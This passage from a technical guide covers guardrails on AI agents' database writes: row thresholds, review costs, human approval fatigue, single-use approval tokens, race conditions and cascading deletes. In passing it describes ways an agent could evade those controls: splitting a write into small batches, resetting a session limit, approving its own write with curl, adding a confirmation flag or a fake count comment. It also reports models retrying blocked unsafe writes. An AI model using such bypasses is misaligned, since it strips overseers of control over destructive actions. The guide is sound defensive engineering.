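The fourth row shows the weakness of a stated number. An agent that has to supply one may run a count with its own faulty predicate, get 90,000 and state 90,000, so the two numbers match even though the predicate is wrong. The expected number has to come from somewhere else, such as the user's request ("close these 12 orders") or a condition on a primary key, which can match at most one row. Users often don't know the exact number, but somebody who asks for last week's abandoned orders can probably say "a few hundred", and the tool can check a range. The shop should also keep a limit per table, because otherwise an agent could get a write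 of any size allowed by stating a large enough number.

### Settings in existing products

Several products have a row limit, but they don't all use it to stop a write. Liquibase, a tool for managing database changes, tries a statement and rolls it back to see how many rows it affects. The example output for its *MaxAffectedRowsAllowedUpdate* check has a maximum of 50 rows, and an older Liquibase guide shows 50 as the default. The check is on by default, but its default severity is 0 ("INFO"), so it returns exit code 0. Scripts normally treat 0 as success, so an UPDATE of 180,000 rows would produce a message and the script would continue. A team that wants to block such writes has to raise the severity. Liquibase has a separate check for DELETE with the same default severity.

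goInception reviews SQL for MySQL databases. According to goInception's *Audit rules and why*, it warns when a write affects more than 10,000 rows, and it can use either EXPLAIN or a real count. Bytebase, another review tool, alerts users above a limit that an administrator sets. Bytebase's *Review Rules* says that it takes the number from EXPLAIN, so it inherits the errors of the planner estimate. The database console from Alibaba Cloud has a configurable maximum, set to 1,000 in an example.

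Among the tools for agents, the PostgreSQL server on Socket's page has two thresholds. It allows a write of up to 100 rows after a preview, requires a person's approval for a larger one, and refuses any write above 10,000 rows with no option to approve it. Actian's *Write Support* describes an MCP server that has no row threshold and by default requires a person's approval for every write.

| Product | Default or documented value | What happens above it |
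|---|---|---|
| Liquibase | 50 | a message, until the team raises the severity |
| Server on Socket's page | 100 and 10,000 | approval above 100, refusal above 10,000 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 1,000 in an example | the write exceeds the permitted maximum |
| goInception | 10,000 | a warning |
| Bytebase | no default documented | an alert |
| Postgres Scout | `maxRows`, no default documented | not documented |
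| Huawei Cloud | 0, which means off; lowest limit 10,000 | an error |
| Actian | no row threshold | a person approves every write |

None of this documentation explains how the developers chose their thresholds. The higher ones suit tools that protect a server from heavy writes or that review human-written scripts. For an agent, 50 or 100 rows is a more cautious starting point, and about as many as a reviewer could read.

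### When a review pays for itself

A shop can work out its own threshold from three numbers. Suppose 2% of the agent's writes are mistaken, each wrong row costs 0.50 to repair, and having a person review a write costs 5. If every row in a mistaken write is wrong, the expected damage from a write of n rows without review is:

```
expected damage = 0.02 × n × 0.50 = 0.01 × n
```

A review that always catches the mistake saves this amount. It pays for itself when 0.01 × n is more than 5, which means above 500 rows. At 100 rows, the shop would spend 5 to avoid an expected loss of 1. At 180,000 rows, it would spend 5 to avoid an expected loss of 1,800. The general formula is:

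```
threshold = cost of a review / (share of mistaken writes × repair cost per row)
```

Tables need different thresholds because their rows cost different amounts to repair. If a wrong price costs the shop 25 in refunds and apologies, the threshold for the price table is 5 / (0.02 × 25) = 10 rows. If the shop can restore a page view for 0.0005, the threshold for `page_views` is 500,000 rows.

The calculation so far assumes that large and small writes are equally likely to be wrong. This is doubtful, because a missing condition makes a write both wrong and large. Suppose the error rates differ by size, while the average over all writes is still 2%:

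| Rows in the write | Share of all writes | Mistaken | Review pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 100 | 90% | 1% | 1,000 rows |
| 101 to 10,000 | 8% | 10% | 100 rows |
| over 10,000 | 2% | 15% | 67 rows |

The shop should let writes of up to 100 rows run without review, because the break-even size for reviewing writes in this group is 1,000 rows. All larger writes are worth reviewing. The threshold therefore drops from 500 rows to 100, although the agent makes as many mistakes overall as before.

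Most of the refusals are still needless. Out of 1,000 writes, the guard would refuse 100, of which 89 are correct and 11 are mistaken. Another nine mistaken writes would get through because they are small, and repairing them all would cost at most 450. Reviewing the 100 refused writes would cost 500, while repairing a single mistaken write of 180,000 rows would cost 90,000 at 0.50 per row.

The formula leaves out damage that nobody can repair, such as a deleted record with no backup. It also assumes that the reviewer catches every mistake. If the reviewer catches only some of them, the shop has to divide the threshold by the fraction caught. For example, if the reviewer catches half, the threshold rises from 500 to 1,000.

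### Reviewers who approve by habit

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. One prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when that prompt came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

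If reviewers catch 13.6% of bad writes, the shop's threshold rises from 500 to about 3,700 rows, and if they catch 5%, it rises to 10,000. They would also miss most of the bad writes above the threshold. These catch rates may be too pessimistic for a shop, because the testers worked in a test environment, where they had little to lose. Anthropic published the study to support its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

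The decline over a session is a reason not to set the threshold too low. A lower threshold sends more writes to the reviewers, who may then look less carefully at each one, including the write of 180,000 rows. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time.

What the approval prompt shows also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had let actions through without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command rather than its effect on the files (some reports fall into both groups). *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in current products show only a single-line raw command. For a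 database, that would be the text of an UPDATE without a row count, so a reviewer reading `WHERE status='pending'` would know no more than the agent about how many rows the write would affect.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much better people decide with more information. They showed 80 volunteers actions proposed by an agent, half of which broke a restriction that the user had set. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

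| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| the exact arguments too | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps too | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| the same facts, with the consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The further gain from reorganising them may be due to chance. With the best prompt, reviewers caught about three quarters of the unsafe actions. At that rate, the shop's threshold would be 660 rows instead of 3,700. However, the study had only 20 people per group and tested e-mail, document and purchasing actions rather than SQL. Half of the actions its reviewers saw were bad, compared with one in nine in the shop's example, so the shop's reviewers may be less alert.

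For the shop, this means limiting the number of confirmation requests and including in each one the user's original words, the row count and some of the matching rows. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests showing whether the user can undo the action and asking for stronger confirmation if they can't. Grouping several writes into one plan may also help. According to Anthropic, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual prompts, though people can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

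### What the refusal should tell the model

Not every refusal needs to go to a person. If the agent forgot a date, it can correct the predicate itself, provided that the error message contains enough information. The server on Socket's page returns its errors as a code, a message and a hint. The shop could use more fields:

```
{
  "code": "ROW_LIMIT_EXCEEDED",
  "executed": false,
  "matching_rows": 180000,
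  "limit": 1000,
  "oldest_match": "2019-03-02",
  "newest_match": "2026-10-06",
  "sample": [
    {"id": 81734,   "status": "pending", "ordered": "2019-03-02"},
    {"id": 1204417, "status": "pending", "ordered": "2024-11-19"}
  ],
  "next_step": "Compare the rows with the user's request. If the
     predicate is too broad, correct it. If it is right, call
     propose_write. Do not split the write into smaller ones."
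}
```

The agent can see from the first fields that it has nothing to reverse and how far the write exceeds the limit. The sample rows help it find a missing condition. The preview tool in Glama's *mutation_preview* returns 5 rows by default and 20 at most. The shop's tool should choose its sample rows at random, because the first few rows in a table are often similar. The oldest and newest dates are even more useful for finding a missing condition, since a request about last week shouldn't match an order from 2019. The sample should include only the columns the agent needs, because everything in it goes into the model's input. A free-text column could contain private details, or instructions that an attacker typed into an order form.

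Will Madden, who leads the engineering of the database toolkit Prisma, argues that the next step needs careful wording because an agent trying to get its command to succeed does what the error message suggests. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), he blames messages that name the way around a protection, such as "Use --force to run this command without user interaction." He traces an accident with 87 dropped tables to this pattern. Prisma 8's messages instead list steps meant to be safe on both development and production databases.

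The error message from Huawei Cloud's row limit includes the row count and an instruction to check the configuration parameter `rds_max_data_mutation_num_per_dml`, but not the limit itself. The instruction is reasonable for an administrator, but the parameter is a session setting, so an agent with free access to SQL could set it to 0 and repeat the write.

A developer who can't change a database's error messages can append guidance for the agent. A PostgreSQL MCP server listed on pkg.go.dev does this by comparing each error with a list of patterns. After "permission denied", for example, it can suggest querying a read-only view.

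An agent that knows the limit could split its write into pieces of 1,000 rows, even if it is instructed not to. The tool should therefore also limit the total number of rows the agent changes during a task. A limit on the number of calls is weaker. PolicyLayer suggests a maximum of 30 calls per minute for Postgres Scout's `safeUpdate`, but at that rate the 180 calls that close every pending order take only six minutes.

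The tool also needs a rule for repeated refusals. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after its automated check has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The shop's tool could stop accepting new versions of a write after the third refusal and send the request to a person.

### Approving one exact write

Suppose the agent has added the date, and 1,200 orders match because it was a busy week. The write is correct but over the limit, so the agent needs permission. A simple design would let it resend the statement with `confirm: true`, but such a flag confirms whatever statement comes with it. A stored proposal limits the permission to one write:

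1. The agent calls `propose_write` with the statement, its parameters and a reason.
2. The tool counts the rows, stores all of this under a random token, and shows the proposal to a reviewer.
3. The reviewer compares the 1,200 rows with the user's request and approves.
4. The tool runs the stored statement and marks the token as used.

PerSQL's propose and apply calls follow this pattern, except that the developer has to add the reviewer. `apply` takes only the token, and the server runs the SQL it stored earlier, so the agent can't replace the statement after the approval. The server on Socket's page requires the agent to resend the statement and parameters with the token. It compares their SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint of the text, with the one from the preview and refuses the write if the hashes differ.

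The fingerprint has to include the parameter values, because `UPDATE orders SET status = ? WHERE status = ?` is the same text whether it updates disputed orders or pending ones.

A token should also work only once. If an approved write raises all prices by 10% and the connection fails before the response arrives, an agent may well send the write again, and a second run would bring the total increase to 21%. With PerSQL, a second `apply` with the same token returns a 404 (not found) error.

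Tokens expire so that nobody can use an old approval after the data has changed. According to PerSQL, its tokens last 10 minutes by default and 1 hour at most. The default on Socket's page is 60 seconds, which is very short for a person. The median decision in Hossain and colleagues' study took 33 to 39 seconds with the more detailed prompts, and those volunteers were already looking at the screen. A reviewer who has to notice the request first will often find that it has expired. A longer expiry gives people time to think but makes the approved count more likely to be out of date, so the tool has to check the count again when the write runs.

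Prisma 8 applies the same idea to changes in a database's structure. Its `db update` command stops if a change would destroy data. If a program ran the command, it returns a structured error that lists each destructive operation, such as dropping a particular column, in `meta.destructiveOperations[]`. The `-y` option then accepts only the operations in the current plan, whereas the older `--accept-data-loss` option accepted any loss. But an agent can add `-y` itself, so the option doesn't guarantee that a person has seen the list.

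### Who may approve

An approval adds little if the agent can approve its own write. PerSQL ties each execution token to the database, the branch and the API token (the secret key that identifies a caller), so nobody can use a stolen execution token with a different key. But `propose` returns the execution token to its caller, so an agent that calls `propose` can then call `apply` with the same key. The shop should therefore keep the key in its own code, give the agent only a function for proposing, and call `apply` after a person has agreed.

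The server on Socket's page offers no approval tool to the agent. The agent's call waits while the reviewer opens a web page that only the same computer can reach, which shows the statement, the agent's reason, the row count and sample rows. If the reviewer rejects the write, the agent receives the reviewer's reason and can propose a narrower write. The page has no login and accepts approvals from any program on that computer. A coding agent with a command line on that computer already has the token and could approve its own write with a single `curl` command. The reviewer's page should require a password that the agent can't read, or run somewhere the agent can't connect to.

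Actian's server requests approval for a write through the user's client, using a Model Context Protocol feature called elicitation. If the person declines or doesn't answer in time, or if the client can't show the prompt, the server rejects the write. That is the right default for an agent that works overnight, when nobody is there to answer. The prompt shows the statement, the table and the database, but not the number of affected rows, which the server returns only after the write has run. An administrator can turn the prompts off, and the server then logs a warning for every write that runs without approval.

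A record of these decisions lets the shop replace the invented 2% with its own figure. The server on Socket's page logs every preview, approval, rejection and execution with its row count. The agent's database account can add rows to this log but can't change or delete them. If reviewers read 100 proposals carefully and reject 11, about 11% of the writes above the threshold were probably mistaken. Nobody reviewed the smaller writes, so the shop would have to check a random sample of them afterwards to estimate how many were wrong.

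## Keeping the count true until the write happens

A row count is correct only at the moment the database takes it. Other programs can change the data between the count and the write. This gap can last minutes if the write needs approval, and it still lasts a fraction of a second when a guard counts and writes within one tool call.

### How 900 rows become 5,900

Suppose a user of the invented shop asks the agent to cancel all orders whose payment failed, and the agent writes:

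```
UPDATE orders SET status='cancelled' WHERE status='payment_failed'
```

At the same moment, the shop's payment program is recording the effects of a bank outage.

| Time | Count guard | Payment program | Matching orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.0 | counts 900 rows, under the threshold of 1,000 | | 900 |
| 10:00:00.2 | | marks 5,000 more orders as failed and commits | 5,900 |
| 10:00:00.3 | sends the UPDATE, which changes 5,900 rows | | 0 |

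The guard counted correctly, but the shop has cancelled 5,000 orders whose customers only needed to try their cards again.

The risk grows with the length of the gap between the count and the write. If the payment program commits one large batch an hour at a random moment, the chance that the batch lands in a 0.3-second gap is 0.3 / 3,600, or 1 in 12,000. If a reviewer takes ten minutes to approve the write, the chance is 600 / 3,600, or 1 in 6. Single new orders rarely matter unless the count is close to the threshold.

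The rows can also change while their number stays the same. If 30 customers pay and 30 other payments fail, the count is still 900, but the write cancels 30 orders that weren't in the original count.

### Replicas, clocks and random numbers

A developer may run the guard's counts on a replica to reduce the load on the main server. If the replica is 30 seconds behind, the count still returns 900 matching orders for 30 seconds after the payment program has added its 5,000. The guard then allows the write, even if the UPDATE runs immediately after the count. The count should therefore run on the server that will execute the write.

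A predicate that uses the current time can match more rows later, even if the data hasn't changed. Suppose the agent cancels orders with `WHERE payment_due < now()` and most payments are due at midnight. A count at 23:55 might find 900 orders, while a write approved at 00:05 cancels thousands. In PostgreSQL, `now()` returns the time the transaction started, so a count and a write in the same transaction use the same cutoff. MySQL's `NOW()` can change from one statement to the next. The tool can avoid the problem by asking the agent to send a fixed time as a parameter.

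Random values cause a less visible error. If the agent picks orders for a free voucher with `WHERE random() < 0.00045`, about 900 of the 2,000,000 orders match, give or take 30. The count and the write each select orders separately, and the two selections usually share one order or none. The row counts look right, but any sample orders a reviewer saw almost certainly didn't get vouchers.

### Changes forced into the gap

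In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested which checks still work when the data changes just before an agent's write. Their test system, ShiftGuard, has sixteen operations on a company's infrastructure, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file or granting a role. Each has safety conditions; for example, the agent may put a copy of a dataset into use only if the copy has passed validation.

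The researchers paired changes that break these conditions with changes that don't. In this example, the row for the dataset copy has a version number that goes up with every change to the row:

| Change just before the write | Version number | Is the write still safe? |
|---|---|---|
| validation fails | 17 to 18 | no |
| an audit field changes | 17 to 18 | yes |
| a monitoring note appears in another table | stays at 17 | yes |

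The operations ran on PostgreSQL, with 3,520 scripted trials for each type of check. A second program made its change at the worst possible moment, which was between the check and the write when the two ran separately.

| Check | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| none | 45.5% | 0% |
| separate check, then an unconditional write | 45.5% | 0% |
| write only if nothing in the test system has changed | 0% | 100% |
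| write only if the row's version is the same | 0% | 80% |
| write only if the safety conditions still hold | 0% | 0% |

The last three checks are part of the UPDATE statement itself, so no other program can act between the check and the change to the row. Using a Serializable transaction or locking the row also produced no unsafe writes.

The percentages depend on the mix of trials. Harmful changes made up 1,600 of the 3,520 trials (45.5%), and the separate check missed all of them. The version check blocked the 80% of harmless changes that raised the version number.

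In another set of runs, the changes arrived at random times. The separate check allowed unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, compared with up to 66.0% without a check. A separate check just before the write therefore removes most of the risk under ordinary conditions, but it fails if a change arrives between the check and the write. Checking the safety conditions inside the write allowed no unsafe writes in these runs either. It was also slightly faster in the forced trials, with a median of 0.19 milliseconds against 0.30 for the separate check.

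In the scripted trials, the proposed action was always correct. To test real models, Zheng and colleagues stored 3,456 proposals from three small models, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B, and replayed the same proposals under each check. The version check allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of cases when it used the version number the model had written into its proposal, and in none when it used the number the tool had recorded when reading the row.

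A model that has seen version 17 may write 18 by mistake. If a harmful change then raises the row's version to 18, the numbers match and the write goes through. Phi-4-mini gave a wrong version number in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its cases ended in an unsafe write. Larger models would probably copy the number more reliably, but the tool can easily remove this source of error by storing the number itself.

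A check on safety conditions covers only the conditions that somebody has written down. The researchers tried five hazards outside them:

- another program starts using a file that the agent is about to delete
- the approval for a role expires
- a newer copy of the dataset is already in use
- another program is already replacing the same credential
- the quota for extra workers runs out

All five got past the condition check in every trial. The version check stopped the three that changed the row itself, but not the new use of the file or the exhausted quota, which the system records in other tables.

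Zheng and colleagues then tried to repair the file case by making the deletion statement search for other users of the file. This stopped the deletion if the new use was already committed, but when the two operations overlapped, all 100 trials still ended in an unsafe deletion. The unsafe deletions disappeared only when both programs had to lock the file's row before doing anything else.

ShiftGuard's operations each write to a single resource, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a row count goes out of date. But a guard that counts rows and then sends an unconditional UPDATE has the same gap as the separate check, because rows can change between the two steps. The result on version numbers also applies to an approved row count, so the tool should store the count itself instead of taking it from the agent. The guard only needs to test whether the row count is still acceptable. Refusing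 a write whenever anything in `orders` has changed would block nearly every write in a busy shop.

The experiment also measured how often models retried an unsafe write after it was blocked. They retried in 48.2% of 1,839 cases when the notice contained only the fact that the version had changed and came with data from a replica, but in 1.6% when it included the failed condition and its current value. If a guard blocks a write because the count has changed, its error message should therefore include the old count, the new count and the reason for the refusal.

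### Recounting just before the write

The simplest remedy is to count again immediately before the write, which shortens the gap between the two from minutes to milliseconds. In *Why your bulk DELETE on Supabase is wrong before you run it*, Faure describes counting 351 orphaned rows to delete in his own production database. Ten minutes later he counted 381, because a scheduled job had added 30.

Faure's rule for bulk writes on a live system is to repeat the count just before the write and stop if it differs from the first by more than 5%. He treats any count older than about 30 minutes as out of date. The change from 351 to 381 is 8.5%, so the rule would have stopped this write. He reports similar drift three times in ten days, but that frequency and both limits come from one developer's experience on a system with frequent scheduled jobs.

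A percentage limit does not suit every write. If the approved write covers 180,000 rows, a 5% limit allows 9,000 more that nobody reviewed, but if it covers ten, the same limit allows no extra rows. The shop could instead refuse any increase over the approved count, or allow a small fixed number of extra rows.

Faure enforces his rule with a script that runs before his coding agent's database calls. It blocks a bulk UPDATE or DELETE unless the SQL contains a comment with the time of the last count. He writes that the script once rejected a 47-minute-old comment, and that a new count showed 12 rows had moved. The shorter script he published in *Quick Win Card #02* checks only whether the comment is there, so yesterday's time also passes. He intends it as a reminder for an honest user. An agent could add the comment without counting anything, so the shop's tool should run the second count itself.

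### Counting and writing in one transaction

With default settings in PostgreSQL or MySQL, putting the count and the UPDATE in one transaction doesn't stop the number of matching rows from changing between them. The result depends on the isolation level, a setting that determines which changes made by other transactions are visible to a transaction while it runs.

PostgreSQL's *Transaction Isolation* explains that under Read Committed, the default isolation level, each statement sees all data committed before it began. The count finds 900 orders, the payment program commits its 5,000, and the UPDATE then starts and finds 5,900.

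A write at this level can also change fewer rows than expected. In the manual's example, a table has two rows with the values 9 and 10, and one transaction adds 1 to both. Before it commits, another program runs a DELETE for the value 10. The DELETE skips the row with the 9 and waits for the row with the 10, which has become 11 by the time the wait ends. It deletes nothing, although a row with the value 10 existed both before and after the change.

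The guard can request a stricter level:

```
BEGIN ISOLATION LEVEL REPEATABLE READ;
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE status='payment_failed';
UPDATE orders SET status='cancelled' WHERE status='payment_failed';
COMMIT;
```

At Repeatable Read, PostgreSQL uses one snapshot, a fixed view of the data, for the whole transaction. The UPDATE looks for rows in the snapshot that the count used, so it changes the 900 orders and leaves the other 5,000 alone. If another program has changed one of the 900 in the meantime, PostgreSQL stops the UPDATE with the error "could not serialize access due to concurrent update". The tool then has to roll back and repeat the whole transaction.

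If a transaction fails and is retried, the guard must count the rows again. In an example on the PostgreSQL wiki, an UPDATE that turns white dots black fails because another transaction has turned all ten dots white. The second attempt changes all ten, including those that weren't white at first. A guard that reused its first count could allow a much larger write than the one it had counted.

PostgreSQL's strictest isolation level, Serializable, also detects conflicts between transactions that read each other's data. A count and a write on the same table don't need this, and it can cause more transactions to fail, especially if the count has no index to use and scans the whole table.

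PostgreSQL allows another solution at the default level, which is to put the count into the write:

```
UPDATE orders SET status='cancelled'
WHERE status='payment_failed'
  AND (SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE status='payment_failed') <= 1000
```

The count and the UPDATE are in one statement and use the same snapshot, so the UPDATE can't find more rows than were counted. If the count is over 1,000, the UPDATE changes nothing and reports 0 affected rows. It also reports 0 if no order matches, so the tool has to find out which happened before it answers the agent.

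MySQL's default level is also called Repeatable Read, but it works differently. According to MySQL's *Consistent Nonlocking Reads*, the snapshot applies to SELECT statements but not necessarily to writes. In the manual's example, a transaction counts 0 rows with the value 'abc', then updates 10 because another transaction has just committed them. In the shop, the guard would count 900 orders and the UPDATE would change 5,900. A second plain count in the same transaction wouldn't help, because it would read the old snapshot and return 900 again.

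Users have lost data this way. In 2006, the reporter of MySQL's *Bug #21694 DELETE FROM is not transaction safe* was exporting a table to a file and then emptying it in the same transaction. The DELETE also removed rows that other programs had inserted after the export. A MySQL developer replied that a plain SELECT reads historical data, recommended a SELECT that locks its rows, and closed the report as not a bug. MySQL added the manual's warning in 2012 in response to *Bug #56060 InnoDB repeatable read anomaly should be documented*, which shows a DELETE removing two rows that a SELECT in the same transaction couldn't see.

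### Locking the counted rows

A SELECT that ends in `FOR UPDATE` locks the rows it returns, so other programs can't change or delete them until the transaction ends. PostgreSQL doesn't accept this clause directly on a `COUNT(*)`, but the guard can put it into a subquery:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM (
  SELECT id FROM orders WHERE status='payment_failed'
  LIMIT 1001 FOR UPDATE
) AS t
```

The lock keeps the 900 counted orders as they are, but in PostgreSQL it doesn't stop other orders from starting to match. The payment program can still mark its 5,000 orders, and at the default isolation level the UPDATE will include them.

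MySQL can also lock the gaps between index entries. If `status` has an index, a locking count at the default isolation level blocks new entries for 'payment_failed', so the payment program has to wait until the agent's transaction ends. The locking count also reads the latest data instead of the old snapshot. At the Read Committed level, MySQL doesn't take these gap locks, so other sessions can insert rows next to the locked ones, according to a warning from the manual quoted in a comment on MySQL's *Bug #119949 DELETE statement fails to delete the row after blocking is resumed*.

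The table shows how many orders the UPDATE changes if the payment program tries to add its 5,000 between the count and the write.

| Database and isolation level | After a plain count | After a locking count |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL, Read Committed (default) | 5,900 | 5,900 |
| PostgreSQL, Repeatable Read | 900 | 900 |
| MySQL, Read Committed | 5,900 | 5,900 |
| MySQL, Repeatable Read (default) | 5,900 | 900 |

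In ShiftGuard, the method that locked the row first completed 89.8% of all trials safely, compared with 74.4% for the condition check, because the harmful change often had to wait until the agent had finished. But those transactions locked one row for about half a millisecond. If `status` has no index, MySQL's locking count at the default isolation level can lock every order in the table, which is another reason not to hold locks while a person reviews the write.

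### Writing only to the rows on a saved list

The guard can save the primary keys of the matching rows and restrict the write to them, including when the write needs approval.

1. The tool selects the `id` of every matching order, up to the largest number it would ever allow, and gets 900 keys.
2. It stores the list with the proposed write, under the same token. It can show the reviewer a sample of exactly these orders.
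3. After the approval, it adds the list to the agent's predicate and runs the write:

```
UPDATE orders SET status='cancelled'
WHERE status='payment_failed' AND id = ANY(?)
```

The 5,000 new orders aren't on the list, so the write can't change them at any isolation level, however long the approval takes. The list also solves the problem with random values if the tool replaces the random condition with the saved keys. Otherwise, the random condition would run again on the listed rows, and the write would change almost none of them.

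The UPDATE has to keep all its other conditions. If seven of the 900 customers pay while the reviewer is reading, their orders are still on the list but no longer match `status='payment_failed'`, so the UPDATE skips them and changes 893 orders. Without that condition, it would also cancel the seven paid orders.

Other details of an order, such as the delivery address, can also change while its status stays the same. The shop could store a version number with each key and skip any row whose version has changed. As in ShiftGuard, this would also skip rows with harmless changes, so it makes sense mainly for data where a mistake would be serious.

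The list needs a stable key. PostgreSQL's hidden `ctid` column gives a row's physical location, and searching by it is very fast. But an update normally moves the row, so a saved `ctid` may no longer lead to it. In *More guidance on ctid*, a 2025 discussion about PostgreSQL's manual, a user describes trouble with concurrent updates after switching from primary keys to `ctid`. The user also wanted the manual to warn people who learn about the column from internet forums or language models. A proposed change, *[PATCH] Remove ctid from self-join examples in UPDATE and DELETE docs*, uses an ordinary `id` column in the examples instead.

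A list of 900 keys fits easily into a parameter, but the tool would store 180,000 keys in a separate table and join the write to it. Tables without a primary key need one of the other methods.

### Comparing the affected rows with the approved number

The last check comes after the UPDATE and before the commit. The tool compares the number of affected rows with the number it approved, and rolls back if the write changed more. In the example, it would find 5,900 affected rows instead of the approved 900 and undo the whole update. The comparison works whatever caused the difference, including a lagging replica, a moving clock or a mistake in the counting query.

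Some programming libraries already do this for single rows. SQLAlchemy is a Python library that lets a program treat database rows as objects and generates the SQL for them (an object-relational mapper, or ORM). If a program changes one such object and the row has disappeared, the UPDATE matches nothing and the library raises an error. Pinto (2026), in *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases*, describes a case from a system that sends marketing messages:

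```
UPDATE statement on table 'dispatch_queue'
expected to update 1 row(s); 0 were matched
```

The system had started to read a batch of rows in advance, which left more time between reading a row and writing to it. During that time, another process deleted some of the rows. When the library found 0 rows instead of 1, it aborted the whole run before the system had sent any messages. The developers' coding agent first blamed an unrelated older problem. The fix was an UPDATE that applies only if the row still exists and is still pending, and does nothing otherwise.

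The error exposed a real race, but requiring an exact match also stopped work that could safely have continued. A count guard should always roll back if the write changed more rows than approved. If it changed fewer, the guard can often commit and report the difference, as with the 893 orders. But if a user asked for twelve particular orders and the write changed only nine, the agent should find out why before the tool commits anything.

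The comparison can't detect a write that changes the right number of rows but includes some that weren't approved. If 30 customers have paid and 30 other payments have failed, the write still changes 900 orders and passes, but 30 of them weren't in the approved set. The saved list prevents this, and the comparison then shows how many of the listed orders the write skipped. The shop can use both in the same transaction.

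## Damage that a row count does not measure

A count guard measures how many rows of one table match one statement. Even if the count is correct and stays correct until the write runs, the write can do far more harm than people would expect from a threshold of 1,000 rows.

### Deletes that spread to other tables

A foreign key is a column whose values must exist in another table. In the invented shop, `orders.customer_id` must hold the number of a customer in `customers`, and `order_items.order_id` that of an order in `orders`. Each foreign key has a rule for what happens to the dependent rows when somebody deletes the row they refer to. In MySQL, CASCADE deletes the dependent rows too, SET NULL keeps them but empties the column, and RESTRICT makes the delete fail.

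Suppose both of the shop's foreign keys use CASCADE. A wholesale buyer has two accounts, a user asks the agent to delete the unused one, and the agent picks the other:

```
DELETE FROM customers WHERE id=512
```

The guard counts one row and allows the write. Customer 512 has 6,000 orders with three items each, so the database deletes 1 + 6,000 + 18,000 = 24,001 rows.

Checking the affected-row count before the commit doesn't help, because MySQL leaves dependent rows out of it. In *Bug #11472 Triggers not executed following foreign key updates/deletes* (Barnir, 2005), MySQL reports 1 affected row when it deletes a department, but it also empties the department column of five employees. In a test by Percona, a company that supports open-source databases, MySQL reported 1 affected row for an UPDATE that changed one product's key. It had changed 898 rows, because 897 order rows referred to that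 product.

Percona also looked for the 897 uncounted rows in MySQL's other figures. EXPLAIN had estimated one row, the session's update counter rose by one, and the Performance Schema, MySQL's built-in monitoring, recorded no updates in the order table. Only a server-wide counter, `Innodb_rows_updated`, rose by 898. That counter also includes other clients' writes, so it isolated the test's updates only because the server was otherwise idle.

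The cause is how MySQL divides work between the part that runs SQL and the storage engine, InnoDB. According to Oracle, which develops MySQL, the SQL part used to start only the change to the parent table, and InnoDB made the dependent changes internally. Version 9.6 moved the dependent changes into the SQL part. Oracle's announcements don't mention a change to the affected-row count, so a developer on version 9.6 or later should test the count with one customer and a few orders.

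The reported row count can be wrong even for the target table. A bug report on MySQL's tracker describes a table that references itself through a second table. A DELETE with no WHERE clause removes both of the target table's rows but reports a count of 1, because deleting the first row triggers a cascade that deletes the second.

PostgreSQL carries out a cascading delete through internal triggers that run separate statements, so the row count it reports covers only the rows that the agent's own statement deleted.

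### Counting the dependent rows

A guard can follow the foreign keys before it allows a delete. MySQL lists them, with their rules, in a system table:

```
SELECT TABLE_NAME, CONSTRAINT_NAME, DELETE_RULE
FROM INFORMATION_SCHEMA.REFERENTIAL_CONSTRAINTS
WHERE CONSTRAINT_SCHEMA='shop' AND REFERENCED_TABLE_NAME='customers'
```

The query that Percona gives, on the system table `KEY_COLUMN_USAGE`, adds the names of the linked columns. With both, the guard works down from the target table:

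1. It counts the customers that match the agent's predicate, and gets 1.
2. It finds that `orders` refers to `customers` with CASCADE, and counts the orders of the matching customers, which gives 6,000.
3. It finds that `order_items` refers to `orders` with CASCADE, and counts the items of those orders.
4. It finds no table that refers to `order_items`, adds up the numbers and compares 24,001 with the threshold.

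The query in step 3 nests the agent's predicate two levels deep:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM order_items WHERE order_id IN (
  SELECT id FROM orders WHERE customer_id IN (
    SELECT id FROM customers WHERE id=512))
```

With SET NULL, the guard counts the dependent rows but normally doesn't count the rows that depend on them, because the dependent rows survive. With RESTRICT, it can skip the count, since the database will reject the delete if a dependent row exists. If tables refer to each other in a circle, the guard needs a depth limit. MySQL stops at 15 levels of nested cascades. If two paths lead to the same row, the sum counts it twice, which is safer than missing it.

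Most updates don't need any of this. An UPDATE cascades only if it changes a column that a foreign key refers to, so closing an order doesn't cascade to other tables.

The shop could also change the rule on `orders.customer_id` from CASCADE to RESTRICT. The agent's DELETE would then fail while customer 512 has orders. The agent would first have to delete the orders in a separate statement, which the guard would count as 6,000 rows and refuse. The change adds no run-time overhead, but any part of the shop's application that relies on the cascade would need new code.

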